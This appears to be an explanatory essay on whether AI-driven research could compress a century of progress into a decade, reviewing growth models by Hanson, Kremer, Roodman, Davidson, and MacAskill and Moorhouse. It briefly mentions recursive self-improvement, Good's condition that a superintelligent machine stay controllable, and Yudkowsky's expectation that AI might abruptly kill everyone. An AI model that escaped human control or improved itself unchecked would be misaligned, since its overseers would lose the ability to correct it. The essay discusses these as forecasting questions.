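# Could the long-run future arrive much sooner than expected, and could anyone see it coming?

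## What would it mean for the long-run future to arrive early?

People usually attach dates to their expectations about the distant future. Someone writing in 2026 might expect cures for most cancers, factories that run without workers or towns on Mars around 2125. The date stands for the amount of change that another hundred years of research, investment and shifting habits would bring at roughly the pace of the past hundred. If the pace rose, much of what people now expect around 2125 could arrive in the 2040s, or even the 2030s.

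The idea is decades old, but artificial intelligence (AI) suggests a specific way it could happen. AI systems that can do research might speed up research in general, and AI research in particular. In a fast scenario, progress speeds up several-fold or more within a decade or two, while in a trend scenario it continues at about its past rate or slows. Comparing the two requires a little arithmetic and being clear about which kind of progress speeds up.

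### The arithmetic of growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year, and a doubling time is the time it takes to double. Growth is exponential when the rate stays the same. For example, a quantity that starts at 100 and grows 10% a year reaches 110, then 121, then about 133. The yearly gains get bigger, but the doubling time stays at a little over seven years. Exponential growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". A savings account that earns 1% a year grows exponentially and takes about seventy years to double.

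Growth is super-exponential when the growth rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. If 100 grows by 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% in the third, it reaches 185 instead of the 133 it would reach at a steady 10%. Hyperbolic growth is an extreme version, in which the rate rises along with the quantity. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on. Any number of doublings then fits into twenty years, at the end of which the formula gives infinity. No real quantity becomes infinite, and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that in finite systems, frictions typically pull the growth rate down well before that point, and the curve bends into an S.

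S-shaped growth looks exponential at first, then levels off near a ceiling. For example, suppose a quantity has a ceiling of 1,000 and its growth rate is proportional to the room left below that ceiling. If it grows by 9.9% a year at a size of 10, it will grow by 5% at 500 and 1% at 900. Anyone who saw only the early years would have trouble telling this from steady 10% growth.

Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). At that rate, it reaches 7.2 times its starting level in a century. Reaching the same level in ten years would take growth of about 22% a year, and output would double every three and a half years instead of every 35. Growth of 20% a year, ten times the usual rate, would multiply output by only 6.2 because the gains have fewer years to compound. Economists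 and AI researchers often express such a change as a speed-up factor, which is the present rate of progress divided by an earlier baseline rate. Here the factor is 10x, since each year brings ten years' progress.

Other rates convert in the same way:

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after ten years | Years at 2% needed for the same gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 10 |
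| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times | 15 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 48 |
| 21.9% | 3.5 years | 7.2 times | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | 132 |

The rates at the bottom could not last, since a century of 30% annual growth would multiply output by roughly 250 billion. A forecast of very fast growth is therefore best read as a forecast of a burst lasting some years or perhaps a few decades, followed by slower growth.

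### Four clocks

Saying that output grew sevenfold leaves out much of what changed over a century. A household in 1925 with seven times as much of everything on sale that year would still have had no penicillin, computers or jet travel. Arguments about the future often shift between kinds of progress that can happen at different speeds. It helps to distinguish four: AI capability, scientific and technical discovery, economic output, and change in daily life and institutions.

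The clock of AI capability tracks what AI systems can do. Researchers measure this by scores on standard tests or by the length of the tasks a system can finish unaided. The term "intelligence explosion" describes a change in AI capability, whether or not it leads to new medicines or higher national income. It refers to a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of the research (recursive self-improvement), so that AI progress accelerates sharply.

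In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) use "a century in a decade" to describe faster discovery. They ask readers to imagine every scientific, intellectual, technological and engineering advance that a steady pace would deliver by 2125 arriving within the next ten years. They consider this likely once AI can stand in for human researchers. They expect the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, where thought and simulation go a long way, while particle physics and drug development would still have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. A century in a decade is therefore an average across fields, and some fields could gain only a few extra years' progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a separate term, the "industrial explosion", for the growth of factories, robots and power plants, which they expect to follow an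 explosion in technology.

"Explosive growth" refers to growth in economic output, and economists often put the threshold near 30% a year. Davidson applies that figure to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Gross world product grows faster than output per person because population grows too. In a shorter companion piece, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), Davidson explains that it has grown by about 3% a year since 1900 and doubles every 20 to 30 years. At 30% a year, it would double every two to three years.

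*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines growth as explosive when output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. A simple threshold of 30% annual growth would also count some recoveries from catastrophes. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 50 and output then rose to 70 in a year, it would have grown by 40% but would still be below its earlier peak. The definition also specifies output as statistical agencies measure it, under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies.

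Even among claims that AI will raise economic growth, the size of the predicted increase varies enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several published claims with a historical growth rate of 2.07% a year. The lowest adds 0.12 percentage points, which shortens the economy's doubling time from about 34 years to 32. The highest comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who suggests that growth could reach 30% a year or more by the end of this decade.

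The clock of daily life and institutions covers how people live, learn and decide, and how fast laws, schools, courts and treaties can adapt. It has no popular slogan, perhaps because few people expect it to speed up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. Three months separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to settle his reply to the Soviet leader. People would notice the change only because their own thinking would not speed up along with research. In another version of the exercise, technology changes at its actual pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed schedules. The American drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it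 held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

Advances in AI may not show up in economic growth, whether their effects are limited or catastrophic. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which machines take over nearly every task but growth stays limited, because a few essential tasks are bottlenecks that do not speed up with the rest. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone. On that view, the explosion would never appear in economic data. Even if both views are wrong, a jump in AI test scores is evidence about AI capability, and a further argument is needed to draw conclusions about laboratories, incomes or parliaments.

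### Good's explosion and Vinge's wall

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

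B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that a machine of ordinary ability would indeed not be worth the cost, but he thought that anyone who could build one could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice as much.

Good's argument doesn't specify how long each round of redesign takes or how much better each new machine is than the last, and both matter a great deal. If the rounds get shorter and the improvements don't shrink, growth is super-exponential. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress may become very slow after a promising start. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't determine which would happen. Good judged it "more probable than not" that somebody would build one within the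 twentieth century, but nobody did.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that people could not foresee what would follow the creation of intelligence greater than human. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He called this point the "singularity", a word he took from a remark that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had attributed to John von Neumann in the 1950s, though von Neumann apparently had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge expected progress to be much faster afterwards, and thought that developments people had believed were a million years away would probably come within the next century. He compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth. Science-fiction writers, he wrote, had been the first to feel an "opaque wall" across the future.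 They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but when they extrapolated carefully, they now found that even the fairly near future was unknowable.

Vinge made forecasts despite the wall, which would rule them out if read literally. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and based this estimate on the steady improvement of computer hardware. If he was wrong, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design, and nothing would ever "wake up". So the wall hides the world after superhuman intelligence arrives much more than the years before, although Vinge thought the arrival itself would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it.

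### What a forecast can tell us

Vinge's window from 2005 to 2030 is a rough probabilistic forecast. A probabilistic forecast gives each possible outcome a probability instead of picking one. A complete forecast of an event's date is a distribution, which gives a probability for every year and a probability that the event never happens. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

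A median date doesn't show how much earlier or later a forecaster thinks a breakthrough could plausibly come. Suppose Alice and Bob both give 2050 as their median. Alice is 80% sure the breakthrough will come between 2045 and 2055. Bob gives it a 20% chance of coming by 2030 and a 20% chance of never coming. A government deciding what to have ready by 2030 could more or less ignore the breakthrough if it trusted Alice. If it trusted Bob, ignoring the breakthrough would carry a one-in-five chance of being unprepared.

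Compounding makes the problem worse. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a decade of growth at the trend rate of 2% a year and a 20% chance to a decade at 22%. The median outcome is that output rises to 1.2 times its present level, as in the trend scenario. The mean is about 2.4 times, which neither scenario produces. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues warn that a mean or median prediction may be of little use to decision-makers when growth is exponential or hyperbolic. Uncertainty about the growth rate also compounds. They estimate that effective compute, the computing power available for AI after allowing for more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in a decade. If it grew fivefold a year instead, the total would be about a thousand times smaller.

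Davidson reported both ends of his distribution in the companion piece for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked. He assigned a probability of at least 10% to AI driving explosive growth this century. He got this figure by multiplying two probabilities: one above 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100, and one above one third that explosive growth then follows. He also assigned at least 25% to the world economy slowing until it doubles only every fifty years or so, a growth rate of about 1.4%. Reporting only one of these estimates would make him seem either an enthusiast or a pessimist about growth.

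Surveys also measure the ends of a distribution worst. Davidson looked at a survey in which experts forecast average growth in output per person up to 2100. Their mean estimate was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and every one of them thought it at least 90% likely that the average would stay below 5%. Bell curves fit their answers well, and a bell curve of that width implies far less than a 1% chance of explosive growth. But the survey never asked about explosive growth, or about any outcome that the experts considered less than 10% likely, so that tiny probability comes from the shape of the fitted curve. The only growth record the survey showed them was that of the twentieth century. Davidson notes that an expert could have given those answers while believing there was a 9% chance of explosive growth, though he doubts that many did, and he is probably right.

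## Has the pace of change jumped before?

The experts in Davidson's survey saw a century of data, during which growth rates in the leading economies hardly changed. But Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while its earliest doublings surely took thousands of years. Growth sped up enormously at some point, so it might do so again.

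What to expect next depends partly on how growth sped up in the past. In *A Note on Historical Economic Growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman and Davidson at Open Philanthropy, divides history into the time before agriculture, the roughly ten thousand years after it, and the two centuries since the Industrial Revolution. Nobody seems to dispute that the last phase is by far the shortest and fastest. Growth could have accelerated continuously, or it could have jumped to a faster pace once or twice and held steady after each jump.

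### Hanson's eras

The economist Robin Hanson worked out the second possibility in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He used 54 estimates of world output going back to two million BC. Most came from DeLong (1998), who took historical population figures and guessed income per person from the rate of population growth. Hanson replaced the population figures for the earliest periods with more recent estimates.

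He proposes that one kind of economy dominates at any time and grows at a constant rate, while a faster-growing kind starts out tiny inside it. Two savings accounts would show the same pattern if one started with $1,000 and earned 1% a year and the other started with $1 and earned 10%. For the first forty years, their total would grow by little more than 1% a year. The small account would overtake the large one after about eighty years, and within another forty the total would be growing at nearly 10%. Someone who watched only the total would see its growth rate jump, even though neither interest rate had changed.

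Hanson's preferred version also lets a new economy either replace the old one quickly or blend with it slowly. It has three eras:

| Era | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The last date looks odd because in this version industry blends with the older economy so slowly that it doesn't become the larger part until 2020. A simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years and needs an extra era after 1730 that Hanson couldn't name. The two versions fit about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. A single hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004.

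In the preferred version of Hanson's growth model, the economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 145 times faster under industry than under farming. If the next era brought a similar change, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. Hanson's December 2000 revision gave this doubling time in days. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicted that within a century or so the economy would switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the switch would take less than five years.

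To date the switch, he assumed that the industrial era would last for as many doublings of world output as an earlier era did. The preferred version gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote. Counting only the doublings of the industrial part gave 2067 and 2075. He also tried a much older era, the growth of the largest animal brains over 550 million years, and got 2072 or 2120 depending on the method. The simpler version adds dates from 1963 to 2162, so these estimates could support almost any date in this century.

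Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. World output grew 37-fold over that period, and the simpler version had predicted 35-fold. The preferred version predicted 22-fold growth because it put industry's takeover at around 2060. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

Growth since 2000 provides another test, and the preferred version does badly. Its formula puts the world halfway through the transition in 2020, growing at the average of the old and new economies' rates, so output should have been doubling about every twelve and a half years. By Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took nineteen years. Growth may still speed up to industry's 6.3-year doubling time, but nobody has seen the world economy grow that fast, and the forecast of a two-week doubling time starts from that rate.

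### More people, more ideas

Hanson's curves describe the acceleration but don't explain it. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) offers an explanation that needs only two assumptions. The first is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of population size. The second is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others. A plough takes the same work to invent whether a thousand farmers or a billion will use it. Under these assumptions, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them.

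The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. For most of history, population grew until people were living near subsistence, so better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. Land was limited, so adding people raised output less than proportionally. If *a* is the share of a percentage increase in labour that shows up in output, *p* is the population and *g* is each person's contribution to the growth of technology, then:

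population growth rate = *g* × *p* / (1 − *a*)

If *a* is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people. Suppose ten million people improve technology by 0.01% a year. Their numbers then grow by 0.03% a year. Once there are twenty million, they improve technology by 0.02% a year and their numbers grow by 0.06%. This growth is super-exponential: the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, even if people become no cleverer.

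Historical estimates suggest that the world's population grew faster as it got larger. In the year 1, there were about 170 million people, and their numbers were growing by 0.06% a year. In 1650, there were 545 million, and growth was 0.23%. By 1960, there were 3 billion, and growth had reached 2%. Kremer found that each extra billion people went with about half a percentage point of extra growth.

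Both series could rise together for some other reason. For example, each invention might make the next one easier, however many people there are. Kremer calculated that in this case a doubling of technology would make it improve eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its progress did not speed up by anything close to that much. He also found that among societies with no contact with each other, those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had faster technological change. The theory does not predict this for modern countries, which can copy each other. Belgium has few people but is rich because it can use inventions from everywhere.

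Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers had fitted a similar curve to population in 1960, without an economic model behind it. When extended, their curve showed world population becoming infinite on 13 November 2026. The curve failed because population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, growth also slows. Technology eventually improves faster than people can multiply, so incomes rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children.

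### Roodman's line to 2047

Roodman applied the same idea to world output, which kept growing quickly after population slowed. He gives the mathematics in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020). In simplified form, his equation is:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B* + *δ* + a random shock

Here *y* is world output, *s* measures how much of it people invest and how well, and *δ* covers losses such as worn-out machines and forgotten skills. *B* determines how the size of the economy affects its growth rate. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero, because size then has no effect, but if *B* is positive, bigger economies grow faster. Roodman estimated *B* at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output multiplies the first term by almost 1.5.

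The random shocks in Roodman's model represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted one smooth curve to the data, but Roodman could use the shocks to simulate many histories from the same starting point. In one of his first twenty simulations, the economy took off by 3000 BC, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. He then ran 10,000 simulations, and actual world output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the results.

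When Roodman started the runs from 2019 instead, half of them reached infinite output by 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never become infinite in the model was about one in 10^69. Davidson restates the result in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* as a 50% chance that annual growth will reach 30% by 2043.

These numbers are much less certain than they look. Roodman's range accounts for random events and for errors in estimating the equation's constants, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. The median date also depends on the data he used. It was 2060 when he used a million years of history with yearly figures after 1950, and 2041 when he kept only one figure per decade for the recent period.

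Roodman treats infinite output as a sign that the model has reached conditions where something it leaves out becomes important, rather than as a forecast. The missing factor could be the time ideas take to spread, changes in people's behaviour, or the Earth's limited flow of usable energy. When he added natural resources to a related simulation, output shot up and then fell to nearly nothing as the resources ran out. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. It could grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

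His own tests show where the equation fails. For each date, he fitted it only to earlier data and checked where the next figure fell in the range it predicted. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 were low. If the equation were right, high and low figures would be scattered at random, but they come in runs. The Industrial Revolution was more sudden than the smooth acceleration the equation predicts, and recent growth has been slower.

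The model does much worse with income per person. Roodman tried both world income per person and income per person in France, which he used to represent the leading economies. With either series, the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BC. The good fit for total output therefore comes largely from population, which accounts for most of the growth in output before 1800. This makes the argument considerably weaker as a guide to how fast technology and living standards will change.

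### A smooth curve or a few steps?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Ben Garfinkel objects that the ancient data are too poor to distinguish a smooth acceleration from a few separate jumps. His case is strong because of how researchers produced the data.

Roodman calculated his first figure for world output, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, by multiplying an estimated population of four million by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. For many dates before 1500, he had population estimates but no incomes, so he assumed that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made the surviving Europeans richer. DeLong's method gives a rise in income per person between the years 1 and 1000, while the economic historian Angus Maddison estimates a slight fall. Kremer and Roodman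 both use population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted that they occasionally pulled numbers "out of the sky."

Hanson's earliest data are even weaker. He relied on just two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC. One, half a million people, came from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the population density in that paper by the area and got 9.65 million. When Roodman asked about the discrepancy, Weiss readily assumed there was a mistake. The larger number is hard to believe too, since the usual estimate for 10,000 BC is only four million. Hanson later called the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor".

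Roodman checked whether errors of this size would change his result. He raised all the figures by the margin of error for their date, which is about 100% for the oldest, and then lowered them all in the same way. The median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This is good evidence that growth accelerated, but moving all the old figures in the same direction can't show whether it accelerated smoothly or in steps.

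The choice of period matters more. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts fitted an accelerating curve to different stretches of history. The predicted growth explosion fell between 1700 and 2000 using data from the first five centuries AD, around 2100 using data from the next five, and in the late twentieth century using data from 1300 to 1950. These dates should agree better if one smooth law governed the whole record.

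A commenter on Garfinkel's post said that everyone knows the data are noisy, and that the useful question is how well a simple model fits them. The commenter complained that neither Garfinkel nor Hanson had measured this systematically. The complaint is reasonable, but Roodman's model is explicit and rigorous and still misses the Industrial Revolution, the event that matters most for deciding whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped.

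The answer affects how to interpret the steady growth of recent decades. If growth accelerates continuously, this steadiness is an anomaly that may soon end. If growth accelerates in steps, steady periods are normal and give little warning of the next jump. AI Impacts reports that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has suggested a way to tell which kind of change AI brings. He calls the takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would bring faster world growth than any in the historical record.

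### Falling birth rates and artificial workers

Growth in the leading economies has not accelerated since the middle of the twentieth century, which is the strongest historical evidence against expecting another acceleration. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820. Roodman found that world output fell steadily further below his model's predictions from 1960 onwards.

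Davidson argues that growth stopped accelerating because Kremer's loop between people and ideas broke. As incomes rose from the late nineteenth century, people in the richer countries lived better and had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to as many extra inventors. Davidson favours models in which each new idea takes more effort to find, so even steady growth needs an ever larger population. These models predict super-exponential growth whenever more output leads to more people, but no acceleration after 1880, so they can account for both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness.

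If population growth sets the pace of invention, income growth should slow when population growth does. But American income per person kept growing at about the same rate while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. American population is a poor measure of the world's supply of inventors, though, because researchers in one country can use ideas from everywhere. Still, Roodman thinks economists have no simple theory of why growth at the frontier has been so steady for two hundred years.

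AI could restore the loop if it did people's work. A company can't use its profits to produce more adult researchers next year, but it could buy more computers to run artificial ones. More output would once again mean more workers and more ideas. Davidson reports that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace labour very effectively.

Roodman gives a simple example of such a loop. An economy starts with one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it can add four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples, from two to six, and output rises ninefold, to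 36. If the number of workers couldn't grow with output, the acceleration would be weaker and might disappear.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, objects in *The Limits to Explosive Growth* that a tiny change in one assumption completely changes such results. When output can buy every input, the forecast depends on how much output rises when the inputs double, which nobody can measure precisely. Growth eventually slows if output even slightly less than doubles, but accelerates towards infinity if output more than doubles.

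Roodman makes almost the opposite complaint about steady growth. In his equations, an economy that can invest in all its inputs, including technology, practically never settles at a constant positive growth rate. Economists get steady growth by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Both complaints seem right, so we can't resolve the matter from the equations alone. The answer depends on how completely AI can replace people and how quickly research gets harder.

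Kremer's loop depended on births, and it broke when people chose to have fewer children. The steady pace of the twentieth century is therefore weaker evidence against a future acceleration, but we can also no longer predict an acceleration from history alone. Figures from 10,000 BC are little help in judging whether AI could take the place of the additional people.

### When a single technology leaps

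A technology can improve suddenly while the economy keeps growing at its usual pace. One way to measure such a discontinuity is to calculate how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain. Suppose the range of the best electric cars had grown by 2% a year and a new battery then raised it by 50% overnight. The battery would count as a discontinuity of about twenty years, because the earlier trend would have taken that long to produce the same gain. If range had been growing by 5% a year, the same battery would be a discontinuity of only about eight years. If the battery also cost five times as much as the old one, range per dollar would have fallen, so there would be no jump on that measure.

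Fast growth in one technology is common, but Hanson notes that it almost always slows once it is limited by the size of the whole economy. A fast-growing activity very rarely raises the whole economy's growth rate to match its own. His best candidate for an exception, which he offers only as a weak suggestion, is science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double, and world output later reached a similar pace. By the time he wrote, computer hardware had doubled in power every year or two for decades, but economic growth had not sped up to match. Rapid progress can also stall, as it did in aviation and spaceflight after fifty years of advances that ended with the first Moon landing and the first commercial flights of the Boeing 747. Roodman points out that the next fifty years brought nothing comparable.

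Examples like these are hard to turn into a base rate, the share of past cases in which something happened. People remember the technologies that improved suddenly, so a list of famous inventions will contain far too many jumps. For a fair count, researchers would have to choose technologies without looking at how they turned out, and include the many, such as pumps and ploughs, that got slightly better every year.

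Jumps in the growth of the whole world economy are easier to count, but there are very few. Hanson's record contains two in roughly the last 12,000 years, to farming and to industry, which implies a chance of less than 2% per century. But far more happens in a modern century than in an ancient one, so it may make more sense to count doublings of world output. Hanson's three eras contain about 26 doublings, or one jump for every 13. At the recent pace of one doubling every 19 years, a century contains about five, which gives roughly a one-in-three chance of another jump within a hundred years. The two estimates use the same evidence but differ by a factor of about twenty.

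Selection affects this count too. Roodman's model, fitted to the full million years, gives an economy that starts like the human one a 97.8% chance of never taking off. He thinks the model may be wrong about this, since it describes the long Malthusian period poorly. But if it is roughly right, the takeoff was lucky, and nobody would be writing economic history in worlds where it didn't happen. The two jumps in the record would then make such events look more common than they are.

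## How could AI compress decades of research into years?

Two arguments suggest that research would speed up enormously if AI restarted Kremer's loop between people and ideas. In the first, companies run so many AI systems as researchers that humans become a small part of the research workforce. The AI systems don't have to improve themselves, because people keep building computers and writing better software at about the usual rate. In the second, AI systems that do research improve AI software, which makes them better researchers. The second argument allows for much faster change, but it depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

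### A second research workforce

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, human research effort grows by at most 4% a year worldwide. They estimate that AI's "cognitive labour", the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do, grows about 25-fold a year.

They get this figure by combining falling costs with growing hardware. When OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in late 2022, it charged $20 for a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. By early 2025, a small model that scored higher on a test of general knowledge cost about $0.04 for the same amount. They estimate that costs fall about tenfold a year. The computing power for running AI models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the industry used both gains to run more copies of the same model, it could run 25 times as many copies each year as the year before.

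The tenfold figure is rough. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it by arguing that running costs fall about as quickly as training becomes more efficient. But they also cite a rule for language models that halving running costs takes a fourfold gain in training efficiency. By that rule, a tenfold gain in training efficiency would cut running costs only to about a third, and the number of copies would grow about eightfold a year, which is still far faster than human research effort would grow.

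They describe AI labour as growing 600 times faster than human labour, because an increase of 2,400% a year is 600 times an increase of 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio, of roughly 80. At 25-fold annual growth, AI labour doubles about every eleven weeks, while human research effort doubles about every 18 years.

Like the small savings account in Hanson's model, an AI workforce can grow this fast for years with little effect on the total. Suppose the world has ten million human researchers and AI systems do the work of 10,000 more. In the first year, the AI workforce grows to the equivalent of 250,000 people, and total research effort rises by about 2%. In the second, it reaches 6.25 million, and the total rises by about 60%. In the third, it reaches 156 million, and the total grows about tenfold. Early in that third year, AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers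 together, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity.

The example assumes that an AI system can do a researcher's whole job. Extra copies don't help much if none of them can choose a promising question or notice that an experiment has gone wrong. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would likely match human researchers within two decades, and possibly in much less than one, mainly because AI systems were improving so quickly on tests of science and programming. They acknowledged that these tests consisted of self-contained problems with quick feedback, while real researchers must choose a direction, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for results. Their growth figure also assumes that research effort rises in proportion to the number of copies, and that the share of computing power used for research stays constant.

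### From more effort to a century in a decade

To convert research effort into progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

rate of improvement = *k* × *S*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology, *S* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda), set at 0.75, allows for researchers getting in each other's way, so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster. The exponent β (beta), set at 2.4, allows for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues derived that estimate from data for 1930 to 2015. Research effort grew about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, but technology kept improving at roughly the same rate.

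With these values, making a century's progress in a decade requires research effort to reach about 600 times its starting level by the end. To make progress ten times faster immediately, effort has to rise about 21-fold, because 21 to the power of 0.75 is roughly ten. But ideas then get harder to find ten times as quickly, so effort must keep growing by 40% a year instead of the usual 4%. Over ten years, that growth multiplies effort by another 29.

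MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to provide far more than this. In their conservative scenario, AI reaches parity only after the largest training runs have stopped growing, and it never speeds up its own improvement. Lower running costs and new hardware still increase AI research effort fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that this would produce more than three hundred years' worth of progress. In their aggressive scenario, effort keeps growing 25-fold a year and rises a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

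The equation covers only thinking, but much research also needs laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold. They compare this with a ten-billion-fold increase in the conservative scenario, but the growth rates they give for that scenario multiply to only ten million. The margin is therefore a factor of about a thousand, which is still large.

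I find the equation itself a bigger worry than the margin.

Bloom's data cover a period in which effort grew about twentyfold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the pattern to a ten-million-fold increase. If λ stayed at 0.75, progress would become almost 180,000 times faster, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They also consider a model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers help less and less because eventually the only thing left to do is wait for experiments. In this model, ten million times the effort makes progress about 13 times faster. Since progress reaches that speed only at the end of the decade, the average speed-up is about sevenfold, and the decade brings about seventy years' progress. It would bring less if ideas got harder to find. Both models give a large speed-up, but the second falls short of a century's progress in a decade,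 and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that their case is no longer clear in that model.

### When AI improves AI

For the economy as a whole, λ divided by β is about 0.3, so when research effort grows steadily at 4%, technology grows at only about 1.25%. The first argument holds despite this low return because AI labour grows so quickly. The feedback argument requires a much higher return, but only in AI software research.

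In this version of the equation, *A* is the efficiency of AI software. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. When AI does all the research, effort equals computing power (*C*) multiplied by efficiency, and the equation becomes:

rate of improvement = *k* × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is proportional to *A*^(λ−β) if computing power stays fixed. As software improves, the growth rate therefore rises if λ/β is above 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1 (so progress is exponential), and falls if it is below 1. This ratio is known as the returns to research, or *r*, and is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

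Suppose λ is 1, so that researchers never get in each other's way, and the first doubling takes six months. The next doubling starts with twice as many AI researchers, but it also takes more work because the easy improvements are gone. If *r* is 2, it takes 1.4 times as much work, so the larger workforce finishes sooner. If *r* is 0.8, it takes 2.4 times as much work, and the larger workforce needs longer. The same thing happens at every later doubling:

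| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 38 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 29 months | 148 months |

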